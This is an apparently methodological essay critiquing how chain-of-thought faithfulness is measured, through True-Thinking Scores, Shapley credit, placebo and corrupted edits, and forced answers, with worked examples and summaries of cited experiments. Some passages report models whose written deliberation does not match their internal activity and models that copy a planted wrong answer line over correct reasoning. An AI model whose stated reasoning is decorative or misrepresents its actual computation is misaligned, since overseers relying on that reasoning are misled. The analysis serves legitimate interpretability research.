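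Averaging the two effects discards some of this information. A pure "and" step and a pure "or" step both score 0.5, the highest either can get. A score above 0.7 requires both effects to be larger than 0.4. The 2.3% of AIME steps above that cutoff are therefore steps that matter whether or not the earlier text is right, such as a line that states the final answer. The cutoff excludes every pure "or" step, although these steps were the reason for adding the second context.

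The cutoff also affects how to interpret the experiments in which Zhao and colleagues manipulate a model's internal state. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between high-scoring steps and steps scoring zero, then used the difference to make the model follow or ignore a step. On MATH, selecting steps by the full score changed the answer in 38.0% and 62.5% of cases in their two tests, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% when they selected by ATE(1) alone. They take this as evidence that ATE(0) is needed. But their usual cutoff for high-scoring steps was 0.9, which requires both effects to be at least 0.8. If they used the same cutoff here, the full score would have excluded "and" steps and kept only steps that decide the answer by themselves, so it can't have done better by including "or" steps.

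The one exception to the limit of 0.5 occurs when two errors cancel. Step 2 of Maya's chain says that the notebook adds 5 dollars. If the program changes 12 to 10 in step 1 and 5 to 7 in step 2, the total is still 17, so the model answers 3 when both numbers are wrong but not when only one is. For step 2, ATE(1) is then 1, ATE(0) is −1, and the TTS is 1. With six equally likely offsets and one relevant number on each side, the errors cancel one time in six. Repeating the measurement with different offsets would reveal these cases.

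### Dividing the credit between step and context

A score of 0.5 for both "and" and "or" steps makes sense if we think of the score as a share of the credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a payoff among players who earn it together. Each player receives the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join.

Let the players be the context and the step, and let the payoff be the probability of y*. A player who hasn't joined yet is in corrupted form. If the step joins first, the context is still corrupted, so the step adds ATE(0). If the step joins second, the context is already intact, so it adds ATE(1). The step's Shapley value is therefore

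[ATE(1) + ATE(0)] / 2,

which is the TTS without the absolute values. Zhao and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it follows directly from the definitions.

For Maya's check, both effects are positive, so the step's share equals its TTS of 0.325. The same calculation for the context gives (0.25 + 0.80)/2 = 0.525. The two shares add up to 0.85, which is how far the probability of "3" falls, from 0.95 to 0.10, when both the step and the context are corrupted.

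Taking absolute values breaks this property. Suppose a step has effects of +0.4 and −0.4, and the probability of y* is 0.70 both when everything is intact and when the step and context are both wrong. The overall change is 0, so the step's share is also 0, but its TTS is 0.4. We therefore can't add the scores up or read them as a step's contribution to the answer.

Leo Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, proposed using the Shapley value to trace how information flows through a chain, after noticing that models, especially larger ones, sometimes seem to ignore parts of what they write. He warned that his analysis was less rigorous than he would have liked. A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values let players join in any order, while language models depend on the order of the text. This objection confuses the order in which steps are restored with their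 order in the text. An experimenter can restore the steps in any sequence while leaving each one in its original position. But many of the resulting texts will be odd, for instance with a correct total directly after the wrong prices.

The TTS also treats the whole context as one player, which gives some steps too much credit. If an answer needs ten steps and any mistake ruins it, the last step gets 0.5 with two players, but would get 0.1 if each step were a separate player.

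Treating steps as separate players is difficult because a chain of 30 steps has 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of intact and corrupted steps. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) reduces the work by sampling combinations to estimate Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in chain-of-thought examples.

### A step that both contexts miss

Using only two players can also hide a step completely. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a triangle whose sides are 13, 14 and 15. The task is to find the distance between the centres of its circumscribed and inscribed circles. The circumscribed circle has radius R = 65/8 and the inscribed circle has radius r = 4. Euler's relation gives the squared distance as R(R − 2r) = 65/64, so the distance is √65/8.

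Suppose, in a variation on the paper's example, that a model writes down R = 65/8 and r = 4, then calculates r again by another method and gets 4. When asked for the answer, it can apply Euler's relation by itself, but it needs R and at least one correct copy of r. We want to test the second calculation of r.

| Earlier value of R | Earlier value of r | Answer with r = 4 recalculated | Answer with the recalculation altered | Effect |
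|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The first row gives ATE(1) and the last gives ATE(0). Both are zero, so the step counts as decorative. But in the second row, where the model got R right and made a mistake in r, the recalculation determines the answer. Corrupting the whole context removed the copy of r that masked the step's effect, but it also removed the value of R that the step depends on.

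With R and the two copies of r as separate players, the Shapley value of the recalculation is 1/6, because the recalculation changes the answer only when it is added after R and before the original r, which is one of the six possible orders. The original r also has a value of 1/6, and R has 4/6.

Such cases may be common, because long chains often repeat one of the several values an answer needs. Zhao and colleagues sort their low-scoring steps into types that include restatements and calculations, and suggest that a low-scoring calculation is redundant or post hoc. The recalculated r is redundant in the original chain. Any "or" step is also redundant in its original chain, and ATE(0) was meant to find "or" steps.

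Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments which change one component of a neural network at a time will systematically miss causes when several similar ones produce the same effect (overdetermination). He also warns that causal dependence isn't transitive, meaning A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. For example, a wrong number in step 1 might prompt the model to write a correction, and that correction might determine the answer, which is then the same as if nobody had altered step 1. So we can't calculate the effect of an early step by multiplying the effects along the chain.

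### Contexts between intact and corrupted

The obvious remedy is to test a step in contexts where only some of the earlier text is wrong. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) develops a general method of this kind. It starts with an imaginary bank that checks men's credit but rejects every woman without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would still reject her if she were a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Changing one fact at a time therefore suggests that neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection. But if we hold fixed that Alice never failed a credit check, she would get the loan if she were a man.

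The causal question depends on which facts we hold fixed, and Urbaniak and colleagues point out that PN, PS and PNS don't account for this choice. Their own measure evaluates necessity and sufficiency while holding different sets of facts at their actual values, then averages the results. ATE(1) holds every earlier step at its original value, and ATE(0) holds none of them.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, an older measure, is 1/(k + 1), where k is how many other things we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In the triangle problem, R has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. The recalculated r has k = 1, because we first have to spoil the original r, so its responsibility is 1/2. The Shapley value for the same step was 1/6 and the TTS was 0. All three numbers come from the same four rows of answers and differ only in how they weight them. Reporting the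 effect in each context is therefore more useful than any single score.

A small set of intermediate contexts would be enough to distinguish the recalculated r from a step that the model ignores in every context. Suppose an experimenter corrupts each earlier value with a probability of one half. One context in four will have R right and r wrong, so the chance of missing the effect in 20 such contexts is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The test takes 40 forced answers per step, so a chain of 50 steps would need 2,000, compared with 200 for the TTS.

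A step's effect is harder to detect when it depends on many other values. If the effect appears only when ten earlier values are right and one is wrong, only one random context in 2,048 will show it. Corrupting each value with a probability of 0.1 improves this to about one in 29, so the experimenter should try several rates of corruption. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, since sampling can take as much computation as trying every combination when the revealing combination is rare.

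Even with a complete set of contexts, changing the text can't show which copy of r a model used in the original chain. One model might read the first copy and turn to the second only if the first looks wrong, while another does the reverse. Both would give the same answer in all four rows of the table.

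## Whether an edited text is the treatment it is meant to be

All of these comparisons assume that an altered step differs from the original only in the information being tested. Suppose the program changes the first line of Maya's chain from "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars" to "Four pens cost 6 × 2 = 14 dollars". This makes the cost of the pens wrong, as intended, but the line now also contains a false multiplication, contradicts the question, and is something the model would almost never write. If the probability of "3" falls, any of these changes could be the cause. If it doesn't, the model may not need the cost of the pens, or it may have corrected the mistake by recalculating the cost.

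The treatment is therefore poorly defined (a consistency problem), and the altered text is very unlikely to occur naturally (a positivity problem). Choosing the text by hand stops a question's difficulty from influencing the treatment, but it solves neither problem.

### Changing one property of a sentence

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they use text as a treatment. Suppose they want to know whether military service makes voters prefer a candidate, so they add a sentence about it to the biography that half the voters read. The sentence also makes the biography longer and may suggest that the candidate is older. Random assignment makes the two groups of voters similar on average, but it can't show whether the military service, the added length or the implied age changed their preference.

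*The Confounder Trap* (2026) expresses this in the notation of potential outcomes. A reader sees the words W and perceives a treatment T along with other attributes Z. Both T and Z are functions of W, and both affect the outcome Y. The effect of interest is the effect of changing T while Z stays the same, but an experimenter can only change W, and new words usually change Z as well. Analysts don't observe Z directly, so they use a learned representation of the text, B, and assume that

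Pr(T=t | B) > 0 for t = 0 and t = 1.

In other words, for any value of B, texts with and without the treatment must both be possible. This is positivity applied to text.

Step 3 of Maya's chain, "The total is 12 + 5 = 17", shows how the assumption can fail. Let T be whether the total is 17 or 19, and let B be the two numbers being added and whether the sum is correct. If the numbers are 12 and 5 and the sum is correct, the total has to be 17, so a total of 19 has probability zero. An experimenter who writes "12 + 5 = 19" changes both the total and whether the sum is correct, and repeating the run won't separate their effects.

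Different edits can help to separate them, because each changes a different combination of properties.

| Version of step 3 | Total | Arithmetic in the line | Agreement with steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 (original) | 17 | Correct | Full |
| 12 + 5 = 19 | 19 | Wrong | Both prices agree |
| 14 + 5 = 19 | 19 | Correct | Cost of the pens differs |
| 14 + 3 = 17 | 17 | Correct | Both prices differ |

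If the true sum "14 + 5 = 19" lowers the probability of "3" as much as the false sum "12 + 5 = 19" does, the drop probably isn't due to the sum being false. If "14 + 3 = 17" also lowers it, the model is reacting to something other than the total, which is still 17.

The random offsets in the True-Thinking Score mostly produce false sums. Each of the three numbers in step 3 can change in six ways, which gives 216 altered versions, and the addition is correct in only 18 of them. So eleven out of twelve versions test the effect of visibly wrong arithmetic along with the effect of a wrong total.

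Egami, Fong, Grimmer and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, argue that nearly all causal inferences from text depend on an underlying representation of it. They warn that estimating this representation can lead to overfitting, in which researchers mistake a peculiarity of their sample for a general pattern. They recommend splitting the data, developing the representation on one part and estimating the effects on the other. Experimenters who edit reasoning could likewise choose their edits on one set of problems and measure the effects on another. Bao and colleagues dropped edits that made no significant difference, and splitting their problems this way would have guarded against keeping edits that seemed to work by chance.

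### Altering some steps and deleting others

Because Zhao and colleagues alter steps that contain numbers and delete those that don't, the scores of the two kinds of step aren't comparable. To see how much this matters, suppose we measure step 3 both ways. The probability of "3" is 0.92 with the original line, 0.30 with a total of 19, and 0.88 with the line deleted (all invented). Writing P(y*|C) for the probability after deletion, we can split the effect of altering the step into two parts:

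P(y*|C,s) − P(y*|C,s') = [P(y*|C,s) − P(y*|C)] + [P(y*|C) − P(y*|C,s')]

0.62 = 0.04 + 0.58

The first part is the benefit of having the correct line, and the second is the harm from a false one. In this example the model hardly needs the correct total, but a wrong total misleads it. For a sentence without numbers, the score includes only the first part. A calculation can therefore score much higher than a plan or an expression of doubt, even if the model relies equally on each.

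This difference would tend to raise the scores of calculations, so it can't easily explain why they make up most of the low-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues found. Calculations may simply be the most common kind of step. Zhao and colleagues also recognise that deletion and alteration are different measurements, and they treat deletion as a separate method, DropStep, when they compare ways of finding influential steps.

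The treatment is different for CommonsenseQA, where most of the reasoning contains no numbers. GPT-5 writes a subtly distorted version of each step. One question asks where to find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the reasoning states that bookstores sell both books and periodicals. The altered version replaces "bookstores" with "train stations", another answer option. The edit makes the reasoning false and also points the model to a specific wrong answer.

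### Corrupting only the numbers in the context

Zhao and colleagues' corruption leaves a context without numbers unchanged, so the second comparison adds nothing. The corruption can also fail when the context contains numbers. In one of their examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. The check scores almost zero, with effects of about 6 × 10⁻¹² in the original context and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the corrupted one.

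The context before the check ends with "cos x/sin x = cot x", which the procedure leaves unchanged because it contains no numbers. The only numbers in the excerpt are coefficients and exponents earlier in the derivation. In both contexts, the model can read the answer immediately before the check begins. The second comparison is meant to test whether a check can lead the model to the answer when the earlier reasoning is wrong, but it can't test this if the earlier reasoning still states the answer. The same problem could affect any question whose answer is an expression, a name or a choice between options.

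With numerical answers, the corrupted context has a different weakness, because Zhao and colleagues draw each offset separately. In the altered check from the same example, the number 1 becomes 4 in one place and −2 in another. If a chain mentions a total of 17 five times, the chance that all five copies receive the same offset is 1 in 1,296. The corrupted chain is therefore usually a text in which the total keeps changing, rather than a coherent wrong solution. A model might sensibly disregard such a text and start again from the question, and ATE(0) would then be poor evidence of how the model handles a single mistake carried consistently through its work.

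### Offsets that don't change the answer

A random offset can also leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the question asks whether Maya can pay with a 20-dollar note, and the model calculates a total of 17 in step 3 and compares it with 20. The offsets can change 17 to 14, 15, 16, 18, 19 or 20. The answer is "yes" in every case, so step 3 may show no effect even though the model relies on it. The experimenter would need to go outside this range and try a total above 20, such as 25.

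In other problems, only some offsets matter. If three of the six change the probability of the answer by 0.60 and the rest have no effect, the average effect is 0.30, but a single draw gives either 0 or 0.60. A researcher who classifies steps from one draw would call this step decorative half the time. A step with one number has only six altered versions, so trying them all takes little compute and gives the exact average. For a step with several numbers, the researcher would have to use a random sample. Eight draws would reduce the standard error in this example from 0.30 to about 0.11.

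### When the chain states the answer

An edit has a very different effect if it changes the sentence that gives the final answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much this matters on GSM8K, whose solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The model read a question with a complete solution and then gave its own final answer. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution by swapping operations and adding one to numbers.

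With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy from 0.970 to 0.210, a loss of 0.760, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it. Garcia then removed the answer line but kept the reasoning. Accuracy without corruption was 0.960, and corrupting the last third now reduced it by only 0.040. The largest loss, 0.063, came from corrupting the middle third. Almost all the apparent importance of the last third had come from the answer line, which did no calculation. Garcia says both losses for the last third come from 300 matched problems, but the detailed results list the loss of 0.760 for a set of 100. The two losses differ by far too much for this to change the conclusion.

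The same pattern appears on MATH with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the accuracy loss from corrupting the last third falls from 0.630 to 0.030 without the answer line. Garcia also made 60 problems whose chains introduce the important quantities early and don't restate the answer. On these problems, corrupting the first third reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 0.800 to 0.033, and corrupting the last third made no significant difference.

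Garcia presents part of this work as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method. But in their test, the model rewrote everything after an inserted mistake, so it had no original answer line to copy. The finding applies most directly to experiments that leave the text after the mistake in place.

In a second test, Garcia kept the reasoning correct and made only the answer line wrong, to see which the models would follow. The table shows how often they gave that wrong answer.

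| Model | Problems | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Followed wrong line | Accuracy, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
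| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The smaller models usually followed the wrong line even though the text also contained the correct working. This happened even when the working was the model's own, so someone else having written it doesn't explain the result. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line added to its own correct reasoning 69% of the time. It also followed the wrong line on 76% of 150 commonsense questions with answers in words.

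The wording of the line also affects the result. The 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B comes from a version with a stronger wrong ending, and it counts answers with a stray minus sign as matches. With the plain ending, the same model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time, against 6% for Qwen 2.5-14B and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. Larger models in the same family therefore seem to rely less on the answer line, although the results for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B show that size isn't the only factor.

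Garcia also concludes that the effect of removing the answer line persists at 14 billion parameters and vanishes at 32 billion. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.17 with the line and 0.02 without it. For Qwen 2.5-32B, corrupting chains without the line lowered accuracy by at most 0.02, but the smaller models also showed small losses on such chains. The better evidence is that giving the 32B model a wrong answer line lowered its accuracy by only 0.02. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode is an exception. On the original chains, its accuracy stayed at 100% whichever third Garcia corrupted, and it fell to 97% only when the answer line was missing.

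### Copying the answer in a corrupted context

The True-Thinking Score avoids part of this problem because it cuts the chain right after the step being tested, so no later line can supply the answer. But many reasoning steps state the answer themselves, and the cut puts such a step immediately before the cue, where it is likely to have the most influence. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a heading before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%.

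One of Garcia's experiments has the same design as the True-Thinking Score, though Garcia didn't test the score itself. The experiment combines correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line. If we treat the reasoning as the context and the answer line as the step, we can calculate the two effects from Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems for each combination.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line | Effect of the line |
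|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The mean of the two effects is about 0.77, and the same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 0.79. A line that only repeats the result would be among the 2.3% of steps that Zhao and colleagues found to score above 0.7 on AIME. The scores would correctly reflect the line's large effect on the forced answer, but calling the line "true thinking" would be misleading.

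Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line, citing a difference in accuracy of 0.01 to 0.05. But that difference applies only when the answer line is correct. When the line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40 in the 3B model and from 0.05 to 0.35 in the 8B model. These models therefore use the reasoning, especially when it conflicts with the stated answer.

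The answer line has its largest effect when the reasoning is corrupted, as it is for ATE(0). If a step in a corrupted context contains the right answer, a high ATE(0) may mean either that the model followed the calculation or that it copied the result. In Maya's check, "20 − 12 = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3", the model could ignore both subtractions and copy the final 3. But a model doesn't always copy an answer it is given. The decorative octagon check that Zhao and colleagues describe states the correct answer, 4.14, and still has almost no effect.

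Larger models may also have this problem. Garcia's test of Qwen 2.5-32B paired a wrong answer line with correct reasoning, so it shows that the line has little effect when the model can get the answer from the reasoning instead of copying it. The experiment with corrupted reasoning covered only the 3B and 8B models, so we don't know how much a larger model would depend on the answer line when everything before it was wrong.

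### Checking whether the model needs the chain

Garcia's experiments also include a control in which the model sees only the question. If the model can answer without the chain, corrupting the chain will have little effect, regardless of how the model normally uses it. Early trials had this problem because they used simple arithmetic comparisons, which models often solved from the question alone. The later experiments mostly avoid it. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 0.97 with the chain and 0.06 without it.

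Garcia recommends three checks for any study that corrupts reasoning:

1. Confirm that accuracy with the chain is significantly higher than accuracy with the question alone.
2. Record where in the chain the answer appears.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains end with an answer line, the researchers should also repeat the experiment without that line. The True-Thinking Score already covers every position. The other checks would take little work. A program can search each step for the reference answer, and one extra forced answer per problem gives the probability of y* from the question alone.

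### Models that notice inserted text

An altered step can also affect a model simply because it looks unfamiliar. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematical, 231 scientific and 326 logical problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from one tenth to nine tenths of the way through, altered it, and let the model continue eight times from each altered version.

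Their seven interventions were:

- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- random characters inserted into a step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- an incorrect next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic

Most models recovered from most interventions. The table gives recovery rates on the mathematical problems for five of the interventions when they were made one tenth of the way through the chain.

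| Intervention | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 85.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Incorrect step | 81.6% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Random characters | 80.2% | 89.0% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Unrelated opening | 82.5% | 94.9% | 48.7% | 96.6% |

The correct step works as a placebo because it comes from another model, like the incorrect step, but contains no mistake. The difference between results with the two steps estimates the effect of the mistake, which is 3.5 percentage points for the smallest model, 0.6 for the 7B model, and zero for QwQ-32B. Judging by the smallest model's 81.6% alone would greatly exaggerate the damage. Some of the remaining failures may be unrelated to the intervention, since a model that solved a problem once can fail on another attempt.

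Irrelevant text reduced recovery more than false reasoning did in several cases. Recovery fell to 84.7% for QwQ-32B after a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, and to 48.7% for EXAONE-Deep-32B after the opening of an unrelated reasoning chain, although neither text gave false information about the problem. A large effect can therefore come from the form of an edit.

Models often expressed doubt after inserted text, writing words such as "Wait", even when the new step was correct. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most interventions before returning to normal within about five sentences. The high rates of recovery from altered steps don't mean that those steps would have low True-Thinking Scores, because the score is measured by making the model answer immediately, which leaves it no chance to write "Wait" and correct itself.

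Paraphrasing, by contrast, roughly halved the share of sentences expressing doubt, to 7 or 8%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. It also shortened the reasoning chains of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the new wording removed the hesitations that help models correct themselves. A simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish paraphrased from original reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy.

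Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of a sample of mathematical paraphrases equivalent to the originals, and the other 7% may have lost something important. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an edit has no effect if it preserves the meaning.

### Whether small edits avoid the problem

Zhao and colleagues argue that their numerical edits leave a step's length, wording and logic almost unchanged. This is a good reason to prefer their method to inserting a paragraph or rewriting the chain. Changing 17 to 19 doesn't remove any expressions of doubt or move the rest of the text, and is unlikely to confuse the model with an unfamiliar style.

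The argument doesn't cover steps that Zhao and colleagues delete, because deletion changes the length and removes all the wording. A small edit to the text can also change its meaning substantially. In the trigonometric check, the offsets change exponents as well as coefficients, so sin²x becomes sin⁻¹x, which normally means the inverse sine, a different function. A careful reader would notice the error and disregard the line, so the near-zero effect doesn't show that the model didn't use the original line.

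Small edits also produce unlikely text. Suppose that after "12 + 5 =", the model gives 17 a probability of 0.999 and 19 a probability of 0.0001. Replacing 17 with 19 makes the continuation about ten thousand times less likely. Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model wouldn't have written often had less influence on its decisions, although their results for mathematics were mixed.

The defence is therefore stronger for high scores than for low ones. If changing one number greatly reduces the probability of the answer, the model must be responding to that number, whether by calculating with it or by copying it. If the probability doesn't change, the model may not depend on the step, or it may have treated the edit as a mistake.

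### Controls for edited steps

Several easy controls would help distinguish these explanations. One is to use several altered versions of each step instead of a single random one, including false sums, correct sums with different numbers, and some changes large enough to affect a yes-or-no answer. Steps without numbers also need meaningful alternatives, and every step should also be tested by deletion so that scores for plans and calculations are comparable.

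The experimenter also needs placebo edits, which change the text but keep its meaning. For step 3, these could be "5 + 12 = 17" or "17 is the sum of 12 and 5". They should change about as much text as the real edits do. If there are m altered versions e₁, …, e_m and k placebos p₁, …, p_k, the adjusted effect is

(1/k) Σ P(y*|C,p_j) − (1/m) Σ P(y*|C,e_i).

This compares wrong information with correct information when the experimenter has edited both texts. Placebos would also test the cutoff of 0.005, below which a step counts as decorative. If harmless rewording typically changes the probability of the answer by 0.02, a score of 0.02 doesn't show that the information in a step mattered, and many steps above the cutoff could be decorative too.

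To separate calculation from copying, the experimenter can hide the answer in both versions of a step. For step 4, the two versions would be "20 − 17 = ?" and "20 − 19 = ?". If the model answers 3 after the first version but not after the second, it must have used the subtraction. But the replacement text can have an effect of its own. When Garcia replaced answer lines with each of three neutral sentences, accuracy was 75%, 61% and 70%. Another placeholder, which mentioned verifying the computation, made Qwen 2.5-7B add a minus sign to 94 of 100 answers. An experimenter should therefore try several ways of hiding the answer. If a step only states the answer, hiding it leaves no calculation to test.

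Researchers should report how likely the model was to write each version, for example as log P(s|C) − log P(s'|C), which they can calculate from the probabilities the model already computes as it reads the text. If low scores occur mainly where the altered text was very unlikely, the model may be rejecting the edits. That explanation is less convincing if plausible edits have equally small effects.

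With five altered versions and three placebos, each step would need 18 forced answers across the two contexts instead of four. A chain of 50 steps would need 900, or 2,700 with five different corrupted contexts. Each answer is only a few tokens long.

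## Whether a forced answer is the right outcome

Even a well-chosen edit can seem to have no effect if the experimenter measures an unsuitable outcome. The True-Thinking Score uses the probability of y* when the chain stops right after the tested step. Zhao and colleagues first define the outcome as whether the forced answer matches y*, then replace this yes-or-no variable with the model's confidence in y*, which can change even when the top answer doesn't.

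A forced answer takes only a few tokens, while letting the model continue can take thousands. The experimenter reads the answer's probability directly instead of estimating it from samples, so running the same prompt again should give the same number. The model also can't correct a wrong total in later text, so any change in the probability is its immediate response to the altered step.

The drawback is that stopping the model is also an intervention. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) calls the cue a "soft intervention" because it pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. A step's score therefore describes the answer the model would give if stopped there, even though the model may not have an answer early in a chain.

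### Steps tested before the model can answer

Suppose a model takes 40 steps to reach the answer 7,304. In step 2, it calculates a quantity that every later step depends on. If it has to answer right after step 2, it can only guess, and the probabilities of "7,304" might be as follows (all invented).

| | Original step | Altered step |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Corrupted context | 0.002 | 0.001 |

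ATE(1) is 0.003 and ATE(0) is 0.001, so the TTS is 0.002 and an indispensable step counts as decorative. This is a floor effect. Probabilities can't be negative, so the difference between two of them can't exceed the larger one. If all four probabilities used to compute the TTS are below 0.005, the TTS must be too, whatever the step contributes later.

*Thought Anchors* makes the same criticism of forced answers in general. If a chain reaches a necessary sentence only near the end, forced answers will be poor at every point before it, and the experimenter can't tell which earlier sentences mattered. Bogdan and colleagues also forced 100 answers at each sentence and compared the answers before and after it. Calculations shifted the answers most, whereas plans had more influence when the model could continue reasoning. A floor effect could explain part of this difference, since a plan usually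 comes before the numbers the answer needs.

Scalena and colleagues measured how suddenly answers form by cutting chains after every sentence, closing the reasoning, and forcing an answer. In solutions to MATH-500 problems by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence was mostly close to either its level with no chain or its level with the full chain. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary, and that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They kept only chains that raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every chain had to contain a rise, but it could have been spread over several sentences.

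The text before the boundary still mattered. On problems from AIME 2025, Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to and including the boundary, and the model kept its original answer in only 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the rest of the chain intact, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. Some of the effect in the first test may come from altering the boundary sentence itself, which could state the answer. But we would also expect this result if many early sentences contribute to the answer and only one of them makes it visible.

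Both Zhao et al. and Thinking Machines find that scores rise towards the end of a chain. Thinking Machines suggests that the model commits to an answer late and that early steps explore without making progress. A floor in the scores would produce the same pattern even if the early steps were essential. This is an inference from how the score works, and neither study tests it.

However, the floor can't explain the whole rise. Once the model has settled on an answer, ATE(1) should fall back towards zero, because altering a late step changes little. If scores stay high up to the last step, ATE(0) may be the reason, because a late line that restates the answer can lead the model to it even when the context is corrupted. Plotting the two effects separately against position would show whether this is right.

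*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds the opposite trend using a different outcome measure. It sorts altered steps by whether the model bypassed the error, corrected it, or carried it through. Models carried through 33.5% of errors early in the chain, 27.4% in the middle, and 22.5% late. More text follows an early error, so the error has more room to spread, and a test that stops the chain right after the altered step can't detect that spread.

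Forcing the answer later doesn't fully solve the problem. If the steps in between are kept, they preserve results from the original step 2, and if the model rewrites them, it may correct the mistake. Reporting the effect with the answer forced at several different points would at least show whether a low score comes from the step or from the point the experimenter chose.

### Answers that are already almost certain

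Differences are also small when y* is close to certain. If all four probabilities are above 0.995, the TTS must again be below 0.005. This ceiling also affects resampling. In one example from Du and colleagues, a hint in the prompt keeps the probability of the final answer near 1.0 throughout, so every step has an advantage near zero.

Models should reach the ceiling sooner on easy problems. *Reasoning Theater*, a study of two large open models by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the models' internal activity often didn't match the deliberation in their text, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks. Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more than difficulty. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, whereas gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68%. The share of decorative steps may therefore partly measure how quickly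 a model settles on an answer, which depends on the problems as well as the model.

One response is to measure effects in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 1.

| Probability of y*, original → altered | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 → 0.994 | 0.005 | 1.80 |
| 0.500 → 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.39 |

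If the effects were the same in both contexts, all three steps would fall at or below the cutoff of 0.005. But altering the step in the first row makes a wrong answer six times as likely, while altering the one in the second row hardly changes anything. The cutoff treats a step that influences a nearly certain answer the same as a step the model doesn't use.

Log-odds have their own problems. A rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-odds, although nobody would see the difference in the model's answers. The average change in log-odds across questions can also differ from the change in the log-odds of the average probability. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of y* from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and from 0.5 to 0.1 on another. The log-odds fall by 2.20 on each question, but the average probability falls from 0.7 to 0.3, a drop of only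 1.69 in log-odds. With differences in probability, both calculations give a drop of 0.4, which is one reason to define an ATE with them.

The better scale depends on the question. Probability suits someone deleting steps to save computing power, who wants to know how often the answer will change. To test whether the model responds to a step at all, researchers should also look at log-odds. Publishing the four probabilities lets readers calculate the effect on either scale.

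### The model's own answer or the correct one

Suppose Maya's model writes that the total is 18 and then answers 2, when the correct answer is 3. To test that line, the experimenter changes 18 to 16. With invented numbers, the probability of "2" falls from 0.85 to 0.10, and the probability of "3" rises from 0.05 to 0.06. The line's effect is therefore 0.75 on the model's own answer and −0.01 on the correct one. The large effect on "2" shows that the line led the model to its mistake, but the effect on "3" shows only that changing the line barely helped the model get the right answer.

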